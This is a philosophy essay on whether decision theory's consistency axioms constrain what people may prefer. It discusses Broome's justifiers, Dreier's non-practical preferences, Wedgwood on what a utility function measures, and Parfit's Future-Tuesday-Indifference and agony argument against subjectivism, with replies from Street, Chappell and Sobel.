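Broome considers two ways to limit how far people can make their preferences consistent by splitting outcomes more finely. The first is a principle of individuation, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. The second lets people split outcomes as finely as they like but adds rational requirements of indifference, which forbid preferring one outcome to another unless they differ by a justifier.

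The principle of individuation and the requirement of indifference have the same effect in practice. If the mere fact that Volkswagen was the alternative does not justify a preference between two Fiat outcomes, the principle of individuation counts them as one, and Herb's preferences are circular again. Under a requirement of indifference, he has two Fiat outcomes but must rank them equally. He still violates transitivity, because he ranks one of them above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above the other. Maurice may avoid this problem, because Broome ties justifiers to whatever makes an outcome better or worse. If refusing the mountains really would be cowardly, and if that makes staying at home worse, then Maurice has his justifier.

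Broome thinks a Humean can accept neither remedy. Both rest on the judgement that a particular preference, such as Herb's for one Fiat outcome over the other, is irrational whatever else the person prefers, and Humeans deny that any preference is irrational in itself. So the moderate "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". This conclusion applies only to what Broome calls practical preferences, which are between options that somebody could actually have to choose between.

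It is not obvious how to tell a justifier from a mere whim. Filipović changes Maurice's story to remove the cowardice. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for doing so after turning down real ones. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat is not, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative. If feeling silly is not a justifier, Maurice can fairly ask why he should ignore a feeling that will spoil his week. Filipović suspects that Broome would need a list of permitted feelings.

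Part of the problem is Herb's story, in which he supposedly cares only about the return but also hates some of the shares. If owning Fiat after refusing Volkswagen would make him miserable, he has an ordinary reason to avoid it, and Broome could call that a justifier. Herb is a difficulty only if his hatred affects nothing except which shares he picks. Any rule that depends on judging reasons will have borderline cases, but this version of Herb is a clear case.

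A Humean might refuse to distinguish outcomes by the alternatives that were available, and Filipović recommends something close to this. He would identify outcomes with things that a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer, so staying home is the same outcome whatever Maurice could have done instead. On this view Maurice does have circular preferences, and so does Sen's guest. Filipović does not think that makes them irrational, so he gives up transitivity as a universal requirement of reason. Someone who takes the first acceptable option, instead of looking for the best one, can have circular preferences without ever cycling through the options. This may be a sensible way for Maurice to plan his holidays, but it doesn't help the moderate Humean much, because the moderate wanted reason to demand consistency, and no utility function can represent circular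 preferences.

### Letting the agent decide what matters

The philosopher Philip Pettit (1991) proposed a more promising rule, which lets the agent decide which differences count. As Thoma's *Decision Theory* explains it, two outcomes count as different if and only if one has a quality that matters to the agent and the other lacks it. Preferring one outcome to the other is not enough to make a quality matter. Otherwise, Herb could cite his preference between the two Fiat outcomes as proof that he cares about the difference.

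Pettit thinks people want outcomes because of the properties those outcomes have. Suppose John would like to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. Going is a single outcome with one property that attracts him and another that puts him off.

This rule does exclude some sets of preferences. Imagine somebody who makes exactly Maurice's three choices but has never thought about cowardice and would not mind being a coward. The two ways of staying home don't differ in anything this person cares about, so they count as the same outcome, and the preferences are circular. The person has to change something, and we can say so without calling any of their concerns unreasonable. Filipović argues that people will nearly always count as consistent under rules of this sort, because the same interests determine both what counts as an outcome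 and how the person ranks it. But that underestimates how often people are merely inattentive. They choose one thing at a time, fail to notice where the choices lead, and would be embarrassed to have it pointed out.

Herb is a harder case, because he can say that he cares about the company Fiat keeps. His preferences don't break the rule unless it excludes some concerns as not worth having. Applying the rule also requires more information than preferences can provide. Pettit accepts this, and says we must use everyday psychology to find out what a person cares about before we can apply decision theory.

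In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) denies that the moderate Humean ever had a problem. Anyone who applies decision theory starts from a description of the choice and assumes that the description includes everything relevant to the agent. A textbook writer who asks which bet to take on the colour of a ball assumes that the reader cares about the prize and takes no pleasure in the colour.

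Mamou's other example is a famous pair of choices about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. Most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. Psychologists usually call this inconsistent, because saving 200 of the 600 means 400 die. They are assuming that these people care only about how many live and die, and the axioms cannot show whether that is true.

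Mamou says Maurice may offer the coarse description or the fine one, but cannot claim that both are complete. Maurice is irrational under the coarse description but not under the fine one, and decision theory has no rule for choosing between them. Mamou takes moderate Humeanism to be a claim about preferences *given* a description. On that reading, it neither accepts nor rejects Broome's two remedies, so the argument that it must reject both fails. He would leave the choice of description to a separate "theory of representation", which nobody has yet worked out.

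Mamou concludes that someone still has to decide how to describe the offer, in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's system as much as in Savage's. In Jeffrey's system, people have preferences about propositions, and the value of a vague proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice gives 3 to staying home without cowardice, 2 to Rome, 1 to mountaineering and 0 to staying home as a coward. If he thinks the two ways of staying home equally likely, plain "home" is worth 1.5 to him, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering, and his preferences don't form a circle. Theories like this seem to make the choice of description harmless, but when Maurice chooses, he knows what he would be turning down, so he never chooses plain "home".

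This seems right as an account of how people use the theory, but it concedes a lot as a defence of the moderate Humean. The Humean makes a claim about what people may prefer, and the outcomes they choose between have not already been specified. If the theory of representation allows whatever Herb says matters to him, his preferences count as consistent. If it does not, it includes the kind of judgement that Humeans reject. Mamou admits that an argument against the Humean might succeed at this earlier stage, when the outcomes are specified. Broome's complaint was that the axioms alone do not refute anyone, so he could agree with what Mamou has shown, which is that they do not refute moderate Humeanism.

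### Preferences that nobody could act on

The philosopher James Dreier (1996) offers a test that Maurice might fail. Maurice is to imagine staying at home without cowardice, as he does when the alternative is Rome, and to compare that with mountaineering. He could never face this choice in practice, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering means refusing to go, but he can still say which he would rather have. He prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. If he does, his preferences only appeared to be circular. Dreier counts him as irrational if he had not noticed the circle, or if he noticed it but did not care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home.

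Maurice's four finer outcomes form six pairs, and he could actually face a choice in only three of those pairs. Transitivity, applied to his preferences in those three, settles what he must prefer in the other three. Dreier calls his preferences in the other three non-practical. Filipović, a critic of the proposal, points out that Savage's theory already requires something similar, even though such preferences may seem too flimsy to be subject to a rational requirement. Savage's agents must have preferences about acts that produce the same outcome however the world turns out. In Thoma's example, one such act would bring great happiness even if the apocalypse came tomorrow.

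Mamou tries to show that passing Dreier's test is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. He invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She picks mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she picks home over Rome, because in Rome she would be homesick if she knew she could have stayed at home. She does not rank home above mountaineering, even when Rome is the alternative she refused, so she fails the test that Maurice passed, though she seems just as reasonable as he does.

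This counts against a test that looks only at home and mountaineering, but the test is easy to repair. In Mauricette's case, we split Rome into two outcomes. She ranks Rome (mountains refused) first, then mountaineering, then home, and then Rome (home refused). Transitivity therefore requires her to prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and someone who loves the city presumably does. Mamou foresees that Dreier might extend the test to every such pair, and complains that the person would then have to check many imaginary comparisons and that the test still would not explain why anyone had these preferences. The first complaint is fair if people must run the test before each decision, but not if the test is only a standard for judging them.

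Mamou's other character, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she would rather stay at home after refusing Rome, relieved to have escaped homesickness, than go mountaineering. She therefore passes Dreier's original test, but her circular preferences still come from her feelings about Rome, and Mamou thinks that passing does nothing to justify them. Perhaps it doesn't, but nothing in her story makes her inconsistent. Dreier's test may correctly show that a set of preferences is consistent even if it doesn't identify the reason behind them.

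Herb causes more trouble for Dreier than Alanis does. Filipović observes that Herb could quite naturally prefer Fiat with Renault refused both to Volkswagen and to Fiat with Volkswagen refused. If he does, he passes Dreier's test. The table of ones and zeros shows that the same is possible for anyone, because it ranks every finer outcome against every other, including pairs that nobody could choose between. Whatever choices people make, some set of preferences about imaginary cases would make those choices consistent. Dreier's test can therefore find a person inconsistent only from what they say they prefer in such cases.

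Whether that is enough depends on what a preference is. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts a definition common among economists, on which preferring A to B means that one would choose A if one had the choice. He adds that the definition must be amended to allow for indifference. On this definition, it is hard to see how Maurice could have any preference between untainted home and the mountains, since he could never face that choice. A Humean who treats preferences as dispositions to choose therefore has no answer to Broome.

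A Humean who thinks of preferences as attitudes that a person can consult in imagination can keep a real, if rather private, demand for consistency. But it is unclear what sort of attitude such a preference would be. If Maurice is judging that one way of staying at home is *better* than the other, his judgement looks like something that could be false, and Hume exempted the passions from rational criticism because they could not be false.

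### What kind of attitude could a utility function measure?

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood raises this question for every Humean, whatever they think of Maurice. A Humean preference has to guide choice and, in any rational person, obey the consistency axioms. Wedgwood argues that neither of the two mental states people ordinarily call preferences meets both requirements, and nor does a third that some decision theorists have in mind.

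When people say they prefer something, they often mean that they *like* it more. Likings are reactions to one aspect of a thing, and they can conflict without anyone being irrational. One can enjoy a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is heartless, or look forward to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* for its ideas and dread its 600 pages. Such feelings do not produce a single ranking. Wedgwood says that if someone produces one by weighing everything up, the result is no longer a liking but something closer to a choice or a judgement.

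So perhaps a preference is a kind of choice, a commitment to go for A rather than B if one goes for either. Since people also pick at random between equally good things, Wedgwood refines this to say that preferring A to B means counting A, but not B, among the options worth choosing. He borrows an example from Broome, in which someone is deciding between a career in the army and a career in the church. Neither seems better, but they do not seem equally good either, since an extra 500 dollars on the army salary would not settle the matter. If these are the only options, both are worth choosing. If the same army career with the extra 500 dollars is added as a third option, the better-paid army career and the church are worth choosing, but the original army career is not. So the person prefers the church to the original army career when all three options are available, but not when only the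 original two are. No utility function can fit this, because an outcome's utility cannot depend on which alternatives are available.

The Humean may want to split the army career into two outcomes, one for each list of alternatives. Wedgwood adds to Broome's reply that proving the representation theorem requires putting the same outcome into every possible lottery. An outcome whose description includes the list of alternatives cannot appear on any other list, so the lotteries the proof needs do not exist. Splitting saves the axioms from the counterexample but leaves no way to derive the utility numbers. One could still say that utility is a psychological quantity that exists whether or not anyone can derive it. Wedgwood thinks this makes some sense for the strength of a desire, but not for a choice, because nobody chooses one thing "more strongly" than another.

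On the last interpretation, to prefer A to B is to *judge* that A is better. The difficulty is that beliefs come in degrees. Suppose someone is 51% confident that A is better than B by only one unit of goodness, and 49% confident that B is better than A by a hundred units. They think A is more likely to be better, but they would be foolish to choose it, since the expected difference is 0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 100, or about 48 units in favour of B. To get the right answer, one must define preferring A as expecting more goodness from it. Such preferences satisfy the consistency axioms because expected values do. But the person's beliefs about goodness now determine their preferences, so utility as a measure of preference is superfluous. Wedgwood gladly accepts this result, which he calls neo-Aristotelian, but the theory is no longer Humean.

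The argument about choice looks like the weakest part, because it infers a preference between two options from a choice among three. The Humean can define a preference between two options by what the person would do if they were the only ones available. On that definition, the person has no preference between the church and either army career, but prefers the better-paid army career to the original one. When all three are available, the person rejects the original army career because they prefer the better-paid one, not because they prefer the church.

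This person doesn't need a single utility function either. Wedgwood himself describes how to represent someone with gaps in their preferences by a set of utility functions, letting them choose any option that ranks first on at least one. Some functions in the set rank the church first and others rank the better-paid army career first, but none ranks the original army career first, which gives exactly the choices he described. His example therefore refutes one definition of preference but not a closely related one. Maurice and Sen's guest, whose choices between *pairs* form a cycle, would still need outcomes to be distinguished more finely.

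Wedgwood also argues against the claim that every rational person has a unique utility function. The theorem requires preferences about infinitely many lotteries, which a finite mind cannot have. Most decision theorists already concede something like this when they require only that a person *could* fill the gaps in their preferences consistently. Such gaps make the person's utilities less precise, but they do not make one set of wants more reasonable than another.

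Wedgwood's list of mental states could also be incomplete. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines preferences as total comparative evaluations that motivate, and Wedgwood objects that this definition doesn't distinguish them from value judgements. A Humean would say that preferences are desires formed after taking everything into account, and that one can weigh a wish for comfort against a concern for a stranger without forming any belief about goodness. Wedgwood says that such weighing is reasoning, so its result must be a choice or a judgement. But a person can think hard about what each option involves and then simply find that they want one of them more. The Humean still has to explain why wants of this kind should have to be transitive, and if the explanation is that they aim at what is better, the Humean has conceded Wedgwood's point.

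### Trivial differences and serious ones

If Broome is right that reason forbids preferences between outcomes that differ only trivially, then reason does not permit every consistent utility function. It excludes any that gives different numbers to Herb's two Fiat outcomes. This is a substantive constraint, meaning that it limits which outcomes a person may prefer to others, and it comes close to Derek Parfit's claim that some arbitrary preferences are irrational in themselves.

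Broome's rule does not rule out the callous agent's preferences. They are not circular, so no outcome needs to be split. The outcomes also differ by a human life, which is a justifier if anything is. A justifier makes it rational to have *a* preference between two outcomes, but Broome's rule does not settle which way the preference must go. Someone who prefers the bruise and someone who prefers the death therefore both comply with it.

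A requirement of indifference can force two outcomes to have the same utility, but it cannot force one to have a higher utility than the other. If the agent's bruise is equally bad on the left arm or the right, the callous agent can assign 0 to both outcomes, just as the considerate agent can assign 0.999999 to both. Broome connects justifiers with goodness, and someone who accepts that connection may also say that people should prefer the better outcome. But his argument against the moderate Humean does not need that step, because forbidding preferences between trivially different outcomes is enough to make transitivity a real constraint.

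A stronger requirement of indifference would rule out the callous agent's preferences. Suppose reason required everyone to be indifferent between getting a bruise and a stranger's getting the same bruise. The callous agent has nothing against the stranger, so presumably prefers the stranger's bruise to the stranger's death, but also prefers the stranger's death to the agent's own bruise. Being indifferent between the two bruises would then violate transitivity.

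But the problem of empty axioms doesn't support a requirement to be impartial. Unlike the difference between Herb's two Fiat outcomes, the difference between one's own bruise and a stranger's is not trivial, and plenty of kind people mind their own bruises more. Anyone who thinks rationality requires impartiality will have to argue for that directly.

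## Are some preferences irrational in themselves?

Broome wanted to forbid preferences between trivially different outcomes because transitivity would otherwise exclude nothing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) defends a similar rule for its own sake. He describes people who have consistent preferences and the right facts but still seem to be making a mistake. If he is right, some utility functions are irrational even though they satisfy every axiom.

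### Tuesdays and miles

Parfit imagines a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures that will come on a future Tuesday. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference. If the man can have a painful operation next Tuesday or a much milder one next Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

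Another man has Within-a-Mile-Altruism. He gives generously when a fire or flood strikes people less than a mile from his home, but nothing when it strikes people a mile and a quarter away. He cares much less about suffering more than a mile away, and isn't just using the limit to keep his charity affordable.

Parfit thinks both men are irrational, because the facts they would have to cite are not reasons. The fact that an agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it to a mild pain, and the fact that a stranger lives just over a mile away is no reason to care less about him. More generally, he thinks a pattern of concern is irrational if it treats equally bad pains differently because of a property that is purely positional and draws an arbitrary line. A positional property concerns where or when a pain occurs, not what it is like.

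He is more lenient toward the common tendency to care more about the near future, because that concern at least varies with how far away an event is. He contrasts this tendency with an imaginary man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain starting in 13 months over two weeks starting in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. It is hard to see why a pain 53 weeks away should matter half as much as one 52 weeks away.

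The sharpness of the line can't be the main fault, though. A man might instead care gradually less about pain the closer it falls to Tuesday, so that pain on a Monday or a Wednesday counts for half and pain on a Friday counts almost in full. He draws no sharp line, but he seems no saner. Closeness to Tuesday is not worth caring about, whereas closeness to the present might be. So we need some view about which properties deserve attention before we can apply the principle, and a Humean will deny that reason supplies one.

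The axioms do not make it inconsistent to ignore pain on future Tuesdays. Suppose a mild pain is 1 unit and agony is 100, and that when a man plans on other days, his utility is minus the total pain he will feel on days that are not Tuesdays. Agony on Tuesday then has utility 0 and mild pain on Wednesday has utility −1, so he prefers the agony. This satisfies the axioms, as any assignment of numbers does. To make him inconsistent, we must also require him to be indifferent between agony on Tuesday and the same agony on Wednesday. Since he ranks agony on Wednesday below mild pain on Wednesday, transitivity would then require him to rank agony on Tuesday below that mild pain too.

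### The critical present-aim theory

Parfit builds his principle into the present-aim theory, which holds that what people have reason to do depends on what they want or value at the time of acting. The instrumental version takes people's desires as they are. The deliberative version replaces them with the desires people would have if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. The critical version, which Parfit prefers, adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that reason may require others. On this version, a person who has any desires that reason requires of them has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil those of their desires that are not irrational.

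Parfit argues for the critical version by returning to Hume's example of the scratched finger. Suppose someone who knows the facts and thinks clearly still prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch, and owns a Doomsday Machine. The deliberative theory implies that it would be rational for this person to switch it on. A defender might reply that nobody who was thinking clearly could have such a preference. If that is true by definition, the defender has already decided which desires are irrational and built that judgment into the meaning of "clearly". If it is a prediction about human psychology, it is hard to check. Even if the prediction were correct, Parfit thinks a complete theory of rationality should still explain what would be wrong with the preference.

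Parfit uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree, and he explains a wholly irrational desire as one that directly gives no reason for acting. So he objects that the Tuesday man's preference goes against the reasons there are, not that the man's attitudes clash with one another. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) later distinguished reasons, which depend on the facts, from the rationality of a desire or act, which depends on the person's beliefs. Someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may rationally jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump.

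Parfit adds that when a person knows the relevant facts, what they have reason to do is also what it is rational for them to do. The Tuesday man knows the facts, so Parfit would call him irrational. But a philosopher who uses "irrational" only for attitudes that don't fit together could accept everything Parfit says about the man's reasons and still call him rational.

Under the critical theory, fewer preferences are irrational than one might expect. Parfit exempts the likes and dislikes involved in bodily pleasure and pain. Some people love cold showers, some can't bear the squeak of chalk, and some enjoy food that disgusts everyone else, and none of them is making a mistake. He also defends choices that look crazy to others. A person might choose the worse of two pains as a penance, or to become tougher. Couples who leap from a cliff at the height of their ecstasy may want their lives to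 end before it fades. He even approves of a whim described by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, the desire for there to be parsley on the moon, since one might simply like the idea.

### What happens when Tuesday comes

The Tuesday man, as Parfit describes him, is a poor test of the Humean view because his preferences change every week and a dealer can profit from the change.

1. On Monday the man has a booking for the mild operation on Wednesday. The dealer offers, for a small fee, to replace it with the agonising operation on Tuesday. The man cares about Wednesday and not about Tuesday, so he pays.
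2. On Tuesday, as the surgeon begins, the dealer offers to stop the operation and restore the Wednesday booking for another fee. The man now cares very much about Tuesday, so he pays again, and probably pays a lot.

He ends up with his original booking and less money, and he has had the first cut for nothing. If he foresees this, he can refuse the first offer. Or he can give his wallet to a friend on Monday so that he can't buy his way out on Tuesday. The dealer then earns only one fee, but the man suffers an agony that he would by then give almost anything to stop.

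A Humean can find fault with the Tuesday man without having any opinion about Tuesdays, because on Monday he makes plans that he will predictably try to undo. This criticism assumes that rational preferences must be consistent over time, a requirement not among the four axioms, and some Humeans will say that a change of preference is no more irrational than a change of taste. The fault is also very common. People discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, so their preferences reverse as an event approaches. Parfit's example in *Rationality and Time* is a man who decides that in five minutes he will wrench a plaster off his leg in one go, but when the moment comes decides to ease it off hair by hair.

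To test whether the *content* of the man's preference is irrational, we have to keep the preference fixed. Sharon Street attempts this in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), and Richard Chappell describes and criticises her attempt in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). On one of Street's readings, the man cares about the pain again when Tuesday comes, so his earlier and later stages are effectively in conflict. On the other, he stays indifferent to the pain even while he feels it.

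Street calls this steadier man Indy and describes his psychology. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he goes through a regular cycle that leaves him detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. Since he stays calm and doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, his willingness to schedule operations for Tuesdays no longer seems mad.

Chappell replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no way to count the days, he might notice that he no longer minded pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His indifference to pain therefore comes before any belief about the date. His pain also feels different on Tuesdays, so his preferences may depend on that difference, and any sensible person who wanted to suffer less would make the same bookings.

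Chappell imagines a purer case, a man whose psychology is the same all week and who cares about Tuesdays as such. He must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine that controls his whole experience. The machine may make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. A man who is truly indifferent to Tuesdays chooses the intense suffering. If Indy, faced with this choice, picks the moderate suffering, he cared about Tuesday suffering all along and had only been lucky enough to avoid it. If he picks the intense suffering, he no longer looks reasonable.

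This reply works against Indy. It also removes the Humean's easy criticism, since the purer man's basic preferences never change. He wants the pain to stop only because the machine has deceived him about the date, and anyone can lose by being deceived, so only his preferences are left to criticise. Chappell finds him "as irrational as ever" but describes this as an intuition, which a Humean can lack without contradiction. Still, the Humean has to say that a man who picks intense over moderate suffering because of the name of the day is making no mistake, which few people will find easy to believe.

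Michael Smith has tried to explain the mistake in terms a Humean might accept. He argues that the Tuesday man's desires are less coherent and unified than other people's because they draw an arbitrary distinction. According to Sobel's (2011) account of the exchange in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Parfit answers that this explanation needs the claims it was supposed to avoid. Most people also draw a distinction when they prefer the less painful of two ordeals. To call only the Tuesday man's distinction arbitrary, we must say that painfulness gives a reason for the preference and the day of the week doesn't. Parfit seems right. "Avoid pain" is a simpler rule than "avoid pain except on Tuesdays", but if simplicity were enough, the most rational person would be indifferent between all outcomes.

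### Mud and radios

Perhaps the trouble with a preference held for no reason is that we don't yet understand it. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, says he doesn't want it for anything. We would naturally look for something he sees in it. The mud might be a symbol, or he might enjoy it or want something to call his own. If he rejects all such suggestions and insists that anything at all can be an object of desire, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense.

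E. J. Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981) quotes her condition that a man must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the thing has the good feature, but the feature must really be one of the many forms of good. Someone who wants a worthless medicine because he thinks it will cure him meets the condition, since health is good.

The philosopher Warren Quinn gives an example that is harder to dismiss as nonsense in his essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). Whenever a man sees that a radio is off, he turns it on. He doesn't want to hear music, news, or anything else. He is just disposed to turn radios on. Quinn thinks this disposition gives the man no reason, not even a weak one, to turn on the next radio.

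We can understand Quinn's man in one sense, because we can predict what he will do. A decision theorist could even assign him a utility of 1 for each radio he turns on. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, bare preferences are possible. But we then need to answer Quinn's question of why such a disposition would give the man a reason to act on it. If a preference is more like seeing one thing as better than another, the man with the mud hasn't told us enough for us to know what he prefers. It would be premature to call him irrational, because the rest of his story might be as harmless as the one about the parsley.

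The Tuesday man is different because he sees some good in what he chooses, which is a comfortable Wednesday. Nobody can understand why the agony on Tuesday doesn't count against it, but Anscombe's condition applies to the thing wanted and doesn't require him to give everything else its proper weight. The callous agent meets the condition for the same reason, since freedom from pain is a form of good if anything is.

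### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit turns indifference to future pain into a general argument against subjectivism about reasons. Subjectivists hold that people's reasons for acting all depend on what would fulfil their desires or aims, perhaps after they have learned the facts and thought them over. This is a claim about reasons, whereas the Humean claim about utility functions concerns what reason permits, but many people hold both. Parfit's argument runs as follows:

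1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid their own future agony, whatever they now desire.
2. Someone could know that agony was coming, think about it clearly, and have no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
3. If subjectivism is true, that person has no reason now to want to avoid the agony.
4. Therefore subjectivism is false.

Parfit's argument has to be about future agony, because a subjectivist can easily explain why someone in agony now has a reason to end it. Sobel, who worked from a draft of the book, explains that Parfit counts a sensation as agony only if the person having it strongly dislikes it, so anyone in agony will want it to stop. Parfit adds that nobody has a reason to like or dislike a sensation. The difficulty for subjectivists arises only when the person doesn't yet care about the agony to come. Sobel also explains that Parfit doesn't argue from morality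 because many subjectivists willingly accept that some people have no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to accept that someone has no reason to avoid agony.

In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), Chappell finds the argument persuasive but more ambitious than it needs to be. Its first premise also conflicts with nihilism, the view that nobody has a reason to do anything. He prefers to attack what subjectivism positively implies, and begins with Bob, who is wondering whether to torture a puppy. If Bob would most want to torture it after thinking clearly, a subjectivist must say that Bob has most reason to do it, which a nihilist never says. A subjectivist must likewise hold that the callous agent has most reason to let the stranger die.

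Sobel accepts the first premise and rejects the third. He points out that Parfit stipulates that a subjectivist can appeal only to *present* desires. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, likewise describes the argument as a threat to "presentist" versions of subjectivism. Sobel instead proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, on which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man in Parfit's original case will badly want the pain to stop, which will give him a reason to be free of it, so the principle gives him a reason on Monday to choose the milder operation, whether or not he cares then.

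Sobel argues that subjectivists can impose this principle even on a man who has no interest in his future, because they already accept principles that don't depend on anyone's approval. For example, the claim that desires give reasons is supposed to hold even for a person who doesn't want it to. The principle also lets the man determine what he will care about and only requires him to take account of it in advance, just as transitivity limits his preferences without telling him which ones to start with. If someone insists that the resulting view is no longer subjectivism, Sobel would keep it under another name.

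He also considers a boy who wants to drive a fire engine when he is fifty but loses the wish long before then. Under the principle, a person has a reason now only because he will have that reason later. If the man's reasons at fifty come only from what he wants then, the boy's wish gives him no reason to drive the fire engine, so the principle can count future desires without counting past ones.

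This seems a good answer to the agony argument, but it does qualify the Humean slogan. On Sobel's view, a man who plans by the utility function that ignores Tuesdays overlooks reasons he has, even though the function satisfies all four axioms. The limit comes from what he will want, not from what is worth wanting, so it is closer in spirit to consistency than to Parfit's principle. Sobel admits that he has not shown his own principle to be true, beyond its being very intuitive. The difficult cases are those where people now reject the values they will later have. Someone who knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people doesn't seem to have a reason today to help his later self do it.

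Street's work offers a way to resist the first premise. On her wider view, what matters depends on the valuer, so there may be possible agents for whom their own future agony does not matter. In *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, Street (2006) argues that realists can't satisfactorily explain how attitudes shaped by evolution relate to evaluative truths that are independent of those attitudes. Applied to the first premise, the argument would be that animals that took no trouble to avoid future agony left few descendants, so people would feel certain that everyone has a reason to avoid it whether or not this was true. That weakens the appeal to certainty, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

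Street's defence of Indy suggests a more direct reply. Once we describe the indifferent person fully, either he won't mind the sensation when it comes, so it isn't agony, or he will mind it, so his earlier and later attitudes conflict. Chappell's machine is a problem for this reply too, because its victim really suffers while his basic preferences stay the same. Street could still say that the man has no reason to avoid the suffering if nothing in his own outlook supports one. Anyone who finds the first premise obvious will count this against her view.

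### Because it is mine

Asked why they would rather avoid the bruise than save the stranger, the callous agent can say, "Because the bruise is mine." The Tuesday man has no good answer to the same kind of question. It isn't obvious whether the callous agent's reason is arbitrary, like "because it will be on a Tuesday", or a good one, like "because it will hurt more".

In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit considers an argument that caring less about later pains is irrational, as is not caring about pains on future Tuesdays. He imagines Proximus, who postpones pains even when this makes them much worse, because he cares less about what is further off. Parfit thinks the best objection to Proximus is that a pain is no less painful for being later. But someone who cares only about his own interests can't use this objection, because a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. If only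 differences in painfulness may count, discounting a pain because it is someone else's is as arbitrary as discounting it because of its date.

But other differences seem to count. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember the last few hours. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his position would hope for the ten hours yesterday, even though that would mean more pain in their lives overall, and most would deny that this hope is irrational. If it can be rational to care whether a pain is past or future, it may be rational to care whose pain it is. Parfit allows that there may be arguments that identity matters in a way that timing doesn't.

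The callous agent also draws a less peculiar line than the Within-a-Mile altruist, who draws his a mile from home and so treats two strangers differently although he will feel neither one's pain. The callous agent treats all strangers alike and separates them from the one person whose pain the agent will feel. Sobel relies on a similar difference to answer Nagel's challenge about why reason should demand concern for one's own future but not for other people. He says that a person lasts through time, so the person's future concerns belong to the same agent, while a stranger's do not.

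Even if "it is mine" justifies some extra concern, one could doubt that it justifies this much. Many people would rather a stranger got a bruise than get one themselves, but the callous agent counts their own bruise as ten times as bad as a stranger's death. The size of that weight shocks people. A principle about arbitrary lines doesn't limit it, because the principle covers only where a person's concern changes, not how much a non-arbitrary difference may count.

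Parfit says that a person with no concern for others is deplorable but "may not be irrational". The odd result is that an altruist who gives generously to everyone within a mile is irrational, while a neighbour who never gives anyone anything may not be. Parfit also uses the critical theory to defend someone who chooses a painful death to save several other people. He argues that a desire to help others, when helping is admirable or a duty, is no less rational than a concern for one's own interests. But even if this sacrifice is rational, indifference to others may be rational too.

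To forbid the callous agent's preference, a defender of the theory would have to add that reason requires everyone to care about the needs of others. The agent would then have a reason to save the stranger even without wanting to. Parfit states this claim, calls it controversial, and leaves it open. Anyone who defends it would also have to say how much concern reason requires, because the callous agent already cares enough to accept a 5% risk of the bruise to keep the stranger alive.

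## Is preferring a stranger's death to a bruise irrational, or only wrong?

Parfit left it open whether reason requires people to care about strangers. Many moral realists think the facts themselves give everyone strong reasons to care, and their objection to the callous agent needs only three premises:

1. The stranger's death is far worse than the agent's bruise, whatever anyone wants.
2. Because it is far worse, everyone has decisive reason to prefer the bruise, meaning a reason that outweighs anything on the other side.
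3. A preference that goes against decisive reasons is mistaken.

It follows that the callous agent's preference is mistaken, even though the agent is consistent. None of the three premises is about rationality, so to call the preference irrational as well, the realist needs a fourth premise, that being rational means responding to the reasons there are. A Humean may answer that the agent satisfies every axiom, but that is compatible with the first three premises and their conclusion.

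### What "worse" means

Hardly anyone would deny that a death is worse than a bruise, but philosophers have used "bad" and "worse" to mean very different things. Parfit (2002) gives examples in *What We Could Rationally Will*. Kant sided with a Stoic who, while suffering from gout, cried out that he would never admit pain was an evil. Parfit thinks Kant took the Stoic to mean that pain is not *morally* bad, when the Stoic was denying that he had any reason to avoid it. The British philosopher David Ross assumed that people have a duty to prevent whatever is bad. Since he thought nobody has a duty to prevent their own pain, he concluded that a person's pain is bad only for other people.

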